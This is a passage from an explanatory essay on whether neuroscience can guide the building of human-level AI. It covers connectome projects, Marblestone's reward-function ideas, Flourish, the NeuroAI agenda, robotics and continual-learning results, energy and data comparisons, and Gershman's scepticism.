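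1. **Slice.** Technicians preserve a piece of brain, stain it and cut it into extremely thin layers, since electrons don't penetrate far into tissue. A cubic millimetre cut into 25,000 layers gives slices about 40 nanometres thick. Cutting is risky, because any tissue lost between two layers leaves a gap in every fibre that crosses it.
2. **Image.** Microscopes photograph each layer in black and white. The stained cell membranes scatter electrons strongly and show up as outlines. Software then lines up the pictures into a single three-dimensional image.
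3. **Segment.** More software decides which outline in one layer continues which outline in the next, and so traces each cell through the block. It also finds the synapses.
4. **Proofread.** People check the tracing for two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one cell into pieces, and a merge error joins two cells into one. Merge errors can do a lot of damage, because a single one may credit a neuron with thousands of synapses that belong to its neighbour.

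In 2015 Jorgenson and colleagues wrote that reconstructing the cells took orders of magnitude longer than collecting the images, and they urged funders to try machine learning. That advice worked, but the remaining errors are expensive to correct. Balwit reports in *Barcoding Brains* that human proofreading made up about 95 percent of the cost of the fruit fly connectome.

E11 Bio, a nonprofit that the biotechnologist Andrew Payne launched in 2022, wants to avoid the electron microscope and most of the proofreading. Its researchers first enlarge the tissue. They soak a slice in sodium acrylate, which forms a gel much like the absorbent material in nappies and attaches to the tissue. The gel's strands are negatively charged, so when the researchers rinse the slice, the strands repel one another and the tissue swells evenly, up to eightfold in one E11 example. A light microscope can then separate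 details that were too close together before.

Expanded tissue still contains millions of similar-looking fibres to trace, so E11 also labels the neurons while the animal is alive. Harmless viruses carry the instructions for a set of short protein tags into the brain, and each neuron makes a random selection of them. After expansion, the researchers wash the tissue with fluorescent antibodies, a few kinds at a time. Each antibody sticks to one tag and makes it glow, and the combination of tags present and absent in a neuron serves as its barcode.

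With n tags that can each be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible barcodes, so 17 tags would give 131,072. E11 says it can produce more than 100,000 combinations. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so hundreds of cells might share each barcode. But the tracing software mostly needs to distinguish neighbouring fibres, which will rarely have the same barcode. If a traced fibre changes barcode halfway along, the software has probably merged two cells, while two loose ends with the same barcode probably belong together. Balwit notes that nobody yet knows how much labour this will save.

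Adam Marblestone, whose nonprofit Convergent Research backs E11, described another advantage of the optical method to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* in December 2025. Light doesn't damage the sample, so researchers can wash and stain it again and see which molecules sit at each synapse, as well as which cells it joins. Marblestone calls the result a "molecularly annotated connectome" and says it wouldn't give the strength of every synapse or allow a simulation. To get further, he plans to record activity in some of the mapped tissue and train a network to predict activity from structure.

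### MICrONS and the cubic millimetre

One American mapping programme, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), did aim to improve machine learning, by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the cortex. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, funded it, and the BRAIN Initiative also contributed money.

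Scientists at Baylor College of Medicine and Stanford showed films and YouTube clips to a single mouse while they recorded tens of thousands of neurons in its visual cortex by calcium imaging. Researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the same cubic millimetre of tissue into more than 25,000 layers and photographed them with an array of electron microscopes. A team at Princeton used machine learning to reconstruct the cells. The project involved more than 150 researchers and took seven years.

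They published the results in ten papers in April 2025. According to the Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025), the block contains more than 200,000 cells, of which about 120,000 are reconstructed neurons, along with four kilometres of axon and 523 million synapses. The data fill 1.6 petabytes and are free to use. In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered DNA's structure, said it was impossible to obtain an exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. MICrONS has come close on the wiring but is further away on the firing, because it recorded only some of the cells and calcium imaging blurs individual spikes together.

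As neuroscience, this is a great achievement. *BRAIN 2025* had called it an "exceptional tour de force" to record from cells and trace their connections in the same study, and MICrONS did both on a huge scale. The map also showed that inhibitory cells, which many biologists had thought of as a general brake, connect selectively. Some work together to suppress many excitatory cells, while others target particular types. Blue Brain's method of inferring connections from the shapes of cells had gone wrong on inhibitory cells of just this kind, so measuring the connections directly was worth the effort.

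By the standard in *BRAIN 2025*, however, the circuit is not yet understood. The researchers identified the cells, mapped the connections and observed much of the activity. But the mouse was dead by the time they had mapped the connections, so they couldn't switch off a mapped neuron to see what changed. They also haven't worked out the circuit's algorithm.

David Markowitz, who had managed MICrONS at IARPA but left that post before the papers came out, called the results "a watershed moment for neuroscience" in the Allen Institute's announcement. He compared them to the Human Genome Project and said they prepared the way for mapping whole brains. He was more cautious about intelligence, saying that MICrONS had created the first platform for studying how structure relates to function "at scales necessary to understand intelligence", which suggests that most of the understanding is still to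 come.

The announcement mentions no improvement in machine learning. Press releases often leave out technical detail, but the programme had "machine intelligence" in its name, so a better learning algorithm would have been an obvious thing to include. Researchers have trained networks on the recordings to predict how the mouse's neurons respond to new films, but that is not the same as extracting a method that makes other machines learn better. So far, MICrONS has benefited from machine learning much more than it has contributed to the field.

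### Reading constraints instead of a program

Dwarkesh Patel asked Marblestone why a wiring diagram of the brain would help explain intelligence when AI researchers still can't explain why a language model is intelligent, even though they can inspect every one of its weights. Those weights are a far more complete record than any connectome, and the brain is much messier than a language model.

Marblestone's answer is that he wants to describe the brain the way a person can describe a language model, by its architecture, learning rule, starting weights, training data and loss function. Those few facts explain how all the model's complicated circuits got there. Under this approach, nobody needs to find the neurons that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and trace how they do it. Circuits like that come from learning, and they may be too complicated for anyone ever to describe neatly.

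Patel replied that engineers know those things about a language model because they built it, not because they read them off the weights. That is true, but Marblestone suggested thinking of the connectome as "a huge number of additional constraints", and did not claim that a learning rule can be read directly off a brain map. Theorists already have ideas about how the cortex might learn. It might use something like backpropagation, or a rule in which each synapse responds only to what happens nearby. It might infer the most likely cause directly from what it senses, or try out many possible causes and keep those that fit. Each idea implies something about the wiring, so a map could rule some of them out.

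Bayes's rule makes the logic precise. (The formula is standard; Marblestone argued in words.) For two theories A and B, and independent facts d₁, d₂ and so on from a map:

P(A | facts) / P(B | facts) = P(A)/P(B) × P(d₁|A)/P(d₁|B) × P(d₂|A)/P(d₂|B) × …

Suppose the two theories start out equally plausible, and the map supplies ten independent facts that are each twice as likely under A as under the other theory. The odds in favour of A become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. No single fact is decisive, and nobody has to read the connectome like a program. This is also why Marblestone prefers one big map to many small experiments. Neuroscientists still lack very basic facts, such as how many kinds of dopamine signal there are, or whether the prefrontal cortex connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual ones. Answering such questions one at a time is very slow, and a connectome would let them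 answer many at once.

The formula also shows how the argument could fail. If A and B predict the same wiring, every ratio is 1 and the map can't help choose between them. So a map can test a theory only if the theory makes specific claims about anatomy. Any version of backpropagation in the brain, for example, needs some way to send early areas information about errors that appear at later stages of processing. A connectome could refute a theory that specifies which cells carry this information and where their axons end, but not one that mentions only "feedback", since the cortex is full of feedback connections. Even for the more specific theory, the connectome would show how the cells are connected but not what signals they carry.

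Bayes's rule can also only compare theories that somebody has thought of. György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist who studies the brain's rhythms, argues that concepts borrowed from psychology and AI are inventions that may not match what the brain does, and that researchers should start from the brain and develop a new vocabulary. If Buzsáki is right, a connectome might help researchers pick the best of several wrong theories. Marblestone takes this seriously and wants part of the research budget spent on modelling a worm or a young zebrafish from the bottom up, with no borrowed concepts. But he is betting mainly on the AI vocabulary, partly because AI built on those ideas works so well and partly because researchers have found some of them in brains.

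Marblestone's proposed maps would also help separate inherited wiring from the results of learning, which a single adult's connectome mixes together. He would like to map one whole mouse brain, the largely innate regions of the human brain, and the whole brains of several mammals with different social instincts. Wiring that differs consistently between species is more likely to come from genes than from one animal's experiences.

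### How a word can become frightening

Marblestone guesses that AI researchers have paid too little attention to loss and reward functions. Machine learning usually relies on simple ones, such as predicting the next word. Evolution could have built many into the brain, with different ones for different regions and stages of childhood, so that together they work like a curriculum.

For this he draws on Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety and who divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and much of the amygdala, starts out knowing little and learns a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It supplies drives, reflexes and rewards, and has its own simple senses. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual area outside the cortex, can detect faces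 or threats without learning to.

The division raises a puzzle. Genes can build a reflex that makes a person flinch from something small and dark that scuttles towards them. They can't contain the English word "spider". Yet someone who hears "there's a spider on your back" is frightened at once, even if nobody has ever said it to them before. Byrnes's proposal, as Marblestone tells it, goes like this:

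1. A spider runs towards a child. The steering subsystem's crude visual detector responds, and the child flinches. The flinch also counts as a bad outcome, so the child learns to avoid that situation.
2. A group of neurons in the amygdala has the job of predicting flinches. Each time one happens, these neurons adjust their connections so that whatever was active just beforehand will set them off more easily in future.
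3. Their inputs come from the learning subsystem, where by now some neurons stand for the concept of a spider. Those neurons were active just before the flinch, so their connections to the predictor get stronger.
4. The same concept neurons respond to a picture of a spider, a book about spiders or the spoken word. When the child later hears "spider", the predictor fires, and the steering subsystem can react to something its own senses could never have detected.

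An engineer might write the simplest version of that predictor as:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(f − p)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of one concept, σ is a function that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the predicted chance of a flinch. The value of f is 1 if the flinch then happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose p was 0.1 when the spider appeared and the child flinched. The error is then 0.9, and the weight from every fully active concept (xᵢ = 1) rises by 0.9η. If the child keeps hearing about spiders without flinching, f − p is negative and the weight slowly falls. This is ordinary gradient descent, but it is interesting because the innate part of the brain supplies the correct answers from which the learned part generalises.

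The same mechanism could work for other drives. In the interview, Marblestone imagined feeling ashamed of having described an eminent researcher's theory badly. Evolution could not have built in a response to AI theories, but it could have supplied crude detectors of status and disapproval, and a predictor trained on those could attach shame to the right ideas. If so, the brain can solve a problem that AI designers also face, which is how to turn a few simple built-in signals into goals about abstract things.

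Marblestone describes the theory as very speculative and says it is hard even to name the exact experiment to do next. In its favour, he mentions that the hypothalamus has more types of cell than the cortex, as one would expect if evolution put most of its detailed programming there. This evidence is fairly weak, because the hypothalamus also controls hormones, temperature and thirst, and may need many cell types for those jobs alone. A connectome would test the theory much better. It could show whether separate innate reactions have separate predictors, and whether the predictors' outputs go back to the cells that produce those reactions. Since this wiring should be mostly innate, it should also vary less between animals than the wiring of the cortex does.

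It is less clear how much of this would help build human-level AI. Marblestone accepts that a very capable machine could probably do without most human reward functions, and might need little more than something like curiosity. Language models already learn language without the social instincts that help babies learn it. Marblestone thinks the main reason to map the steering subsystem is to learn how to give machines decent motives. So the region where his theory makes its clearest predictions about wiring may not be the one that would speed up AI most. His organisation backs the development of mapping technology, so he has an interest in the case for it, although he was frank about the doubts.

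### Flourish's bet on the cortex

Private investors are now funding a narrower search. The neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded Flourish in 2025. The company has raised $500 million, more than the BRAIN Initiative's entire 2026 budget, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth of the money came from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

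Flourish plans to have neuroscientists and AI researchers work together in a laboratory with its own electron microscopes. They will focus on cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that many researchers think are important for processing information. The company hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm" there and reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which reproduces part of a Wired article, quotes Flourish's Reardon as wanting a synthetic brain "that runs on 50 watts or less". A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a single chip in an AI training cluster uses more than 600. Flourish also wants the system to be capable of continual learning, which means learning new things after release without losing old ones. In the shorter term, it plans to put such a model on consumer devices,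 and it is in talks with a chipmaker.

All of these are plans. The coverage of the launch describes no working model, benchmark scores or measurements of power use, and Wired says the founders haven't yet worked out how to match the brain. The $500 million shows only that investors think the bet is worth making, though they may know things that the public doesn't.

The case for the bet rests on comparing how much data and power brains and AI systems need. Reardon says that a baby learns English from a couple of hundred thousand utterances, whereas a language model has to be trained on practically everything ever written. The gap is real, but the baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how much of its advantage comes from an algorithm in the cortex and how much from innate structure elsewhere. The fair measure of power use is energy per task,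 because a brain serves one person while a data-centre chip can answer many people at once. Some of the brain's efficiency may also come from its hardware, since neurons run slowly at low voltages and store memories where they compute. If hardware explains most of the difference, a newly discovered algorithm running on ordinary chips would not get Flourish down to 50 watts.

Flourish and Marblestone are also looking in different places. If the cortex repeats one general algorithm many times, studying a small piece closely might be enough to find it. But if the brain's advantage lies mostly in its many innate reward functions, even the best map of the cortex would leave them out. MICrONS gives some early evidence on the first possibility. The team put its cubic millimetre of cortex online in 2021, four years before the main papers, along with recordings of activity in many of its cells, and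 nobody has yet found a core algorithm in it. But 523 million synapses are a lot to search, and Flourish intends to add experiments on tissue that can still respond.

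## The case for borrowing principles from the brain

Marblestone and Flourish both want new brain maps before they settle how the brain learns. The third camp would start sooner by borrowing general principles from the brain, such as how it protects old memories while forming new ones.

### The brain as a guide to a vast search

The best-known statement of this view is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), whose four authors all worked at DeepMind, the AI company Hassabis co-founded. They argued that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work. Like Jain and Lichtman, they concluded that engineers should study the brain, the one design known to work.

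How much this helps depends on how rare working designs are. If one design in a million works, a blind search takes about a million attempts, and a hint that improves the odds to one in a thousand saves 99.9 percent of them. If one in ten works, even a perfect hint saves only nine attempts. Engineers don't search blindly, but the brain is still less useful as a guide if there are many routes to general intelligence. In 2017, nobody could tell how many there were. Language models have since become much more capable with a design that doesn't look much like a brain, which is some evidence that working designs are less rare than the DeepMind group assumed.

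The group also thought neuroscience could help check ideas that engineers already had. If an algorithm performs a bit worse than hoped, but neuroscientists then find that the brain relies on it, a laboratory would have good reason to keep working on it instead of dropping it. This could save a lot of money, but only if neuroscientists can say with confidence which algorithms the brain uses, and they still can't do that for backpropagation, the most important one.

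In Marr's terms, Hassabis and colleagues were interested in the brain's goals and algorithms, and much less in its physical mechanism. They contrasted their approach with Blue Brain's on this point. They considered biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", so an engineer could drop any detail that didn't help.

### The embodied Turing test and the three gaps

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and colleagues turned this general advice into a research programme. The 27 authors include Marblestone and the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Their central proposal is an "embodied Turing test". In Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, a robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's.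 For example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

The reason for starting with animals is that evolution has been refining their perception and movement for over 500 million years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. The group inferred that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching animals' abilities, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller.

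AI has not developed in that order. Models now pass medical licensing exams and write software, yet no robot can match the behavior of a beaver. Machines evidently didn't need animal skills first to do a great deal of abstract work, though those skills may be useful in other ways.

The programme's latest statement, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, came out of a meeting of about seventy researchers and programme managers that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) accept that making current models bigger may keep producing gains, but they name three gaps that they think scaling alone is unlikely to close: AI handles the physical world badly, it stops learning once its developers release it, and it uses far too much energy and data. They suggest principles from neuroscience for each gap.

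Not every neuroscientist agrees that AI needs this help. Dan Yamins, who works on both neuroscience and AI, argued in a 2024 discussion at Stanford that artificial systems can work well without modelling biological ones, so the two fields could develop independently (Huckins, *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*). The 2026 paper has the advantage that its claims about scaling are specific enough to check.

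### Bodies that share the work

The main principle for physical action is co-design of body and controller. Brains evolved together with the bodies they control, so each is fitted to the other. An owl, for example, locates a sound partly from the delay between its two ears. Roughly,

delay = d · sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the ears, θ is how far the sound is from straight ahead, and c is the speed of sound. With ears 5 centimetres apart, a sound directly to one side produces a delay of about 146 microseconds. In a head twice as wide, that delay would mean the sound was only 30 degrees off centre. The same neural circuit would therefore point the larger owl in the wrong direction.

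A well-built body also reduces the brain's work. Tendons act as springs that store energy when a foot lands and release it on the next step, so the nervous system has less to control. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, which detect slipping and pressure in great detail. According to Zador and colleagues, most robots are rigid machines whose bodies and control software come from separate teams.

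A second proposed principle is to learn by predicting the results of one's own actions. An infant first watches things, then pushes them and sees what happens, and later experiments on purpose. A robot could follow the same sequence, predicting what its cameras and touch sensors will detect after each movement and adjusting its model whenever the prediction is wrong.

The paper says that AI "cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes". That claim was already too strong when the draft appeared in May 2026. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* shows a humanoid robot unloading a dishwasher, putting the dishes away, then reloading and starting the dishwasher, all in four minutes and without human help. In June, a robot from the Chinese company GigaAI cleared a table and loaded a dishwasher in a model apartment in Wuhan, as Shen and Du (2026) reported in *China's first general-purpose humanoid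 robot undergoes real-home trials*.

Those were demonstrations in places the companies had chosen. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review of robots, found that the main obstacle was coping with new places and objects. By February, robots could fold laundry and tidy bedrooms fairly reliably, sometimes in homes they had not seen before. Nobody had shown a robot cleaning a whole kitchen, and cooking was at an early stage.

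The most informative result since then came in September, when Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The robot had to put toys in a basket, fold towels and make a bed. It completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to Bernard (2026), in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*. Under the strict scoring, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and an attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety. But Figure had trained the robot on these same three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service, gives these conditions in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

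As a controlled comparison, Figure also trained a second model with the same architecture, settings and chore data, but without first training it on Index, the company's huge collection of videos of people doing everyday things. That model succeeded only 8 or 9 percent of the time, depending on the report. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that performance rose steadily as Figure added more Index data. Figure's explanation, in *Introducing Index*, is that "Generalization is a Data Problem".

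Other robotics groups have found much the same. Physical Intelligence trained versions of its model π0.5 that each left out one kind of training data. With all the data, the model handled unfamiliar objects correctly 94 percent of the time. This fell to 74 percent without data from the web, and to 31 percent without one of its sets of data from other robots. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found that robots benefit from data on human movements only once their earlier training is large and varied enough. One would expect this pattern if scaling were closing the gap.

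The results don't refute co-design. Figure designs its own robots, and the current one has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. Nobody has compared a better body with more data at equal cost, so co-design might still be the cheaper way to make robots reliable. A robot that fails 44 percent of the time at three chores has plenty of room to improve. But most of the recent progress in getting robots to work in unfamiliar homes came from data, and the engineers used records of human behaviour, which they could collect without studying the brain.

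The physical gap also has limited relevance to human-level AI, because the term covers mental work. A machine could qualify without being able to make a bed. Zador and colleagues would reply that thought depends on physical experience. A child learns the word "heavy" after months of lifting things, while a language model learns it from other words. That may limit what language models understand, but their supporters could fairly ask which mental tasks the models cannot do as a result.

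### Fast memories and slow ones

Learning after release is hard because a neural network tends to overwrite old knowledge as it learns, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose, for example, that a network has a single weight w, and its loss is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. Training on A sets w to 1. If the network then trains only on B, w moves to 3, and the loss on A rises from 0 to 4. Training on an equal mixture of both tasks puts w at 2, with a loss of 1 on each. A real network has billions of weights, and training can often find values that work well for both tasks, but only if it continues to include both.

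According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the brain avoids this problem by having two kinds of memory:

1. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores an experience after one or a few exposures. It uses a small and distinctive set of cells for each one, so similar experiences don't overwrite one another.
2. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays the patterns of activity that went with those experiences.
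3. The cortex learns a little from each replay. Because new experiences arrive mixed with older ones, it can absorb them without losing what it already knows.
4. Over many replays the cortex picks up what the experiences have in common, and many of the details fade.

The arrangement lets an animal learn quickly and remember for a long time, which is hard to do with a single network. DeepMind used a simple version of it in a system that learned to play Atari games. The system stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, so it didn't learn only from what had just happened. Hassabis and colleagues called this store "a very primitive hippocampus".

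The brain also controls when it learns. A simple equation for this is

Δw = η · m · e

where Δw is the change in a synapse's strength, η is the step size, and e records how active the two cells have recently been together. The value of m comes from neuromodulators. Dopamine can signal that a reward was better or worse than expected, for example, while noradrenaline signals that something is new. When m is close to zero the synapse hardly changes, however busy the cells are. This would let an animal ignore most of what happens to it and learn a lot from the few events that matter. The real signals interact in ways that neuroscientists are only starting to understand, so the equation leaves out a good deal.

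Another idea from the brain is to protect the synapses that matter most. When a mouse learns a task, some of the synapses involved grow larger and become harder to change, and they can stay that way for months. When experimenters used light to undo the growth, the animals forgot. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation does something similar in software. While the network learns task B, it minimises

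L = L_B + Σ kᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢᴬ)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, wᵢᴬ is the value that weight i had after task A, and kᵢ is larger for weights that matter more to task A. Each weight behaves as if a spring were pulling it back to its old value. In the toy network, a stiffness of k = 9 would let w move only from 1 to 1.2. This preserves performance on task A, but the network hardly learns task B. The method therefore works best when the two tasks depend on different weights.

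The camp's case is strongest in continual learning, where replay and protected weights are both standard tools with a clear connection to neuroscience. They also show that useful principles don't have to come from large-scale maps. The theory behind replay dates from 1995, and the evidence on protected synapses came from watching small numbers of them under a microscope.

Progress on this gap is uneven, but some narrow AI systems can now learn after deployment, so the flat statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that they cannot is no longer right. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual-learning methods, which are designed to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, on predicting which machines at Bosch need maintenance. The factory introduced 25 product configurations over five years and produced too much sensor data to keep it all. The methods cut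 cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with a wide range of alternatives. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a model for robots that adjusts while it plans, for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

For language models, developers have mostly worked around the problem. A model can look things up in documents, process millions of tokens (word fragments) of recent text at once, or write notes to itself. Zador and colleagues object that these methods "simulate memory without implementing learning", because the model's weights stay the same. That may not matter in practice if the model still does its job better the next day. The objection is stronger for skills that are hard to write down, such as recognising from a machine's sound that it is about to fail.

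Computers, unlike brains, can store old training data exactly, so a company can train a new model on old and new data together. This amounts to replay with a perfect memory, and it works, but it is expensive and slow. The brain's method is most valuable where nobody can store the data or afford to retrain, as at Bosch, or where a robot has to adapt on the spot.

### Sparse signals

The brain is energy efficient partly because its cells rarely fire. A cortical neuron that fires once a second, with spikes lasting a millisecond, is active 0.1 percent of the time. Between spikes, it sends no signals for other cells to process.

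By contrast, one layer of an ordinary network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs performs 100 million multiplications at every step, whatever the input is. If only 0.1 percent of the inputs were active, and each active input sent a 1, each output would only need to add up the weights from ten inputs. The whole layer would need 100,000 additions, which is a thousand times fewer operations, and addition is simpler than multiplication. Engineers call this sparse, event-driven computing.

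The saving is hard to get on a GPU, which is fast because it performs huge numbers of identical operations at once. Picking out ten inputs that change from moment to moment can leave most of the chip idle. Moving data between memory and processor also takes far more energy than the arithmetic, and a synapse avoids this by storing a value where it is used. Neuromorphic chips copy both features. Zador and colleagues say the savings are substantial for suitable tasks, but wider use will require new algorithms designed for these chips. Their long-term target is a machine that matches today's large computing clusters while using less than a kilowatt.

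Mainstream AI has meanwhile adopted a coarser kind of sparsity. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network selects which of many sub-networks process each token, and the others do nothing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, or about 5.5 percent. Like the brain, this design leaves most of the network idle, but it has no spikes and runs on ordinary GPUs.

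### Twenty watts for twenty years

The usual comparison sets the brain's power use against the energy needed to train a model. A brain running on 20 watts for 20 years uses

0.02 kW × 24 × 365.25 × 20 ≈ 3,500 kWh

or 3.5 megawatt-hours. Zador and colleagues in 2022 put the energy for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, and the 2026 paper says a frontier model takes about 50,000. Both are outside estimates. Meta disclosed the computing time for its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B: 30.84 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours for V3, or about 1,950 megawatt-hours at the same rating.

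| | Energy (MWh) | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 20 years | 3.5 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020), estimate | over 1,000 | over 280 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 1,950 | 560 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 21,600 | 6,200 times |
| Frontier model (2026), estimate | 50,000 | 14,000 times |

The figures calculated from chip hours leave out cooling, other equipment and the experiments that came before the final run. Even so, DeepSeek trained its model with about an eleventh of the energy Meta had used a few months earlier, and the model scored at least as well as Meta's on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. Its engineers used ordinary methods such as lower-precision arithmetic and mixture of experts. Engineers are greatly reducing the energy needed to reach a given level of ability, but the biggest training runs keep using more energy because companies use the savings to train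 larger models.

The strongest reply to the comparison is that a company can train a model once and copy it for everyone, while each human brain has to learn for itself. Llama's training energy comes to about 22 kilowatt-hours each for a million users, which a brain uses in about six weeks. The training energy per user falls below the brain's 20-year total with as few as 6,200 users.

This leaves out the energy needed to run the model, whereas the brain's 20 watts covers both learning and thinking. Running energy grows with every user and every question, so copying the model doesn't reduce it. It matters most for robots and phones that have to run the model on a battery. Figure's robot, for example, lasts five hours on a charge. The brain's example looks most useful for these devices, although battery power limits where human-level AI could run more than whether anyone can build it.

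### A hundred million words

The gap in data is larger. Children hear something like 100 million words by their early teens, and many hear fewer. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child hears.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the model. A child also sees, touches and moves things, which the word count doesn't include, and the model learns far more facts, in many more languages, than any child does. But neither difference obviously accounts for a factor of 100,000.

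Evolution gives a baby a head start, which may explain part of the gap and complicates Flourish's comparison. Animals are born with useful structure, such as visual cells that already respond to edges. Engineers usually start a network with random weights, which Zador and colleagues compare to building an organism from a random genome. On this view, the child's 100 million words are the last stage of a much longer process, and the child is more fairly compared with a model that has already finished most of its training. Such a model also learns new tasks from much less data. For example, Figure's Helix 2.5 needed half as much data for a new chore as a comparable version of the earlier Helix 02.

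But the human genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. Storing a single bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion or more synapses would take at least 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. Evolution must therefore have supplied something more compact than a setting for each synapse, such as a general layout, rules for growth and learning, and built-in rewards.

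This helps the case for borrowing principles. If a few hundred megabytes of instructions allow a child to learn language from so few words, those instructions would be well worth having. Marblestone's guess about reward functions is one idea of what they might contain. But compact instructions can still be hard to find, and nobody knows whether engineers could work them out by studying a brain more easily than they could discover their own.

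Some of the brain's advantage may also come from how people choose what to learn. The physicist Surya Ganguli, whose comments Huckins reports, points out that people look for unfamiliar books and ask questions when they are confused, while language models take in vast amounts of repetitive text. Ganguli said in 2024 that researchers hadn't quite got this kind of active learning to work with deep learning. Because the idea is about behaviour, engineers could pursue it with psychology experiments, without recording from neurons.

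As with energy, a company has to supply the training data only once, and companies have largely done so for language. Learning from fewer examples would matter more in areas where trillions of examples don't exist, such as rare diseases, new scientific instruments or the habits of a single user.

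## The case that artificial intelligence needs little from neuroscience

Most sceptics think engineers could learn something from brains, but doubt that those trying to build human-level AI should spend much time studying them. Samuel Gershman, who runs a computational neuroscience laboratory at Harvard, is an unusual sceptic because his own field would benefit if he were wrong. He says he would welcome useful ideas from neuroscience, but he thinks people have oversold past examples of such ideas, and he offers a general argument against expecting too much.

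### The innocent eye

Gershman argues that nobody can discover how a brain computes just by looking at recordings and wiring diagrams with an "innocent eye". Researchers have to decide which patterns to look for, and that depends on the theories they already hold. Giving the data to a statistical program doesn't solve the problem, because the program is also built on assumptions about the data's structure, and somebody still has to interpret the output.

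For example, a neuron in a monkey's brain may fire faster and faster while the animal watches a cloud of dots and decides whether they are drifting left or right. Without a theory, this is just a rising line on a graph. A statistician might recognise it as a running total of evidence:

total = Σ ln [P(xₜ | right) / P(xₜ | left)]

Here the monkey sees xₜ at moment t and chooses "right" once the total is high enough. Suppose both directions were equally likely at first, and each glimpse is 1.5 times as likely if the dots are moving right as if they are moving left. Each glimpse then adds about 0.41, and eight give at least 95 percent confidence. Abraham Wald developed this procedure during the Second World War to inspect batches of military supplies, and neuroscientists later found it useful for describing neurons.

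Gershman gives several similar examples of neuroscience drawing on theories from outside biology. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication systems, led to theories of how the senses compress signals. Physicists' methods for describing large collections of particles led to models of memory.

In a podcast debate, Brain Inspired's *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman* (2021), Gershman argued that engineers can't do much with data that neuroscientists collect without a theory. He also argued that if neuroscientists already have a computational theory, engineers can program it directly without looking at the biology. He compared a brain to a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. He said that someone who came across one on the sidewalk, and had never heard of such a machine, would find it extremely hard to understand by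 handling it.

The first half of the dilemma is convincing and a serious problem for anyone who expects a large map to reveal an unknown "core algorithm". The second half is weaker. Engineers usually have many plausible theories, and testing each one at full scale is expensive, so it would help to know which of them the brain uses. Marblestone's plan is to use a connectome to choose between existing theories, which does not require anyone to approach the data without a theory. Data can also surprise people who have a theory, and people often invent a new theory because all the existing ones have failed.

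### Seeds that might scale

Gershman's opponent in the debate was Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who also worked at DeepMind and co-wrote its 2017 paper on neuroscience and AI. Summerfield didn't dispute the dilemma, but replied that neuroscience doesn't need to supply finished theories. He said it can supply "seeds", small, interesting principles about how information processing works, a few of which may grow into something powerful.

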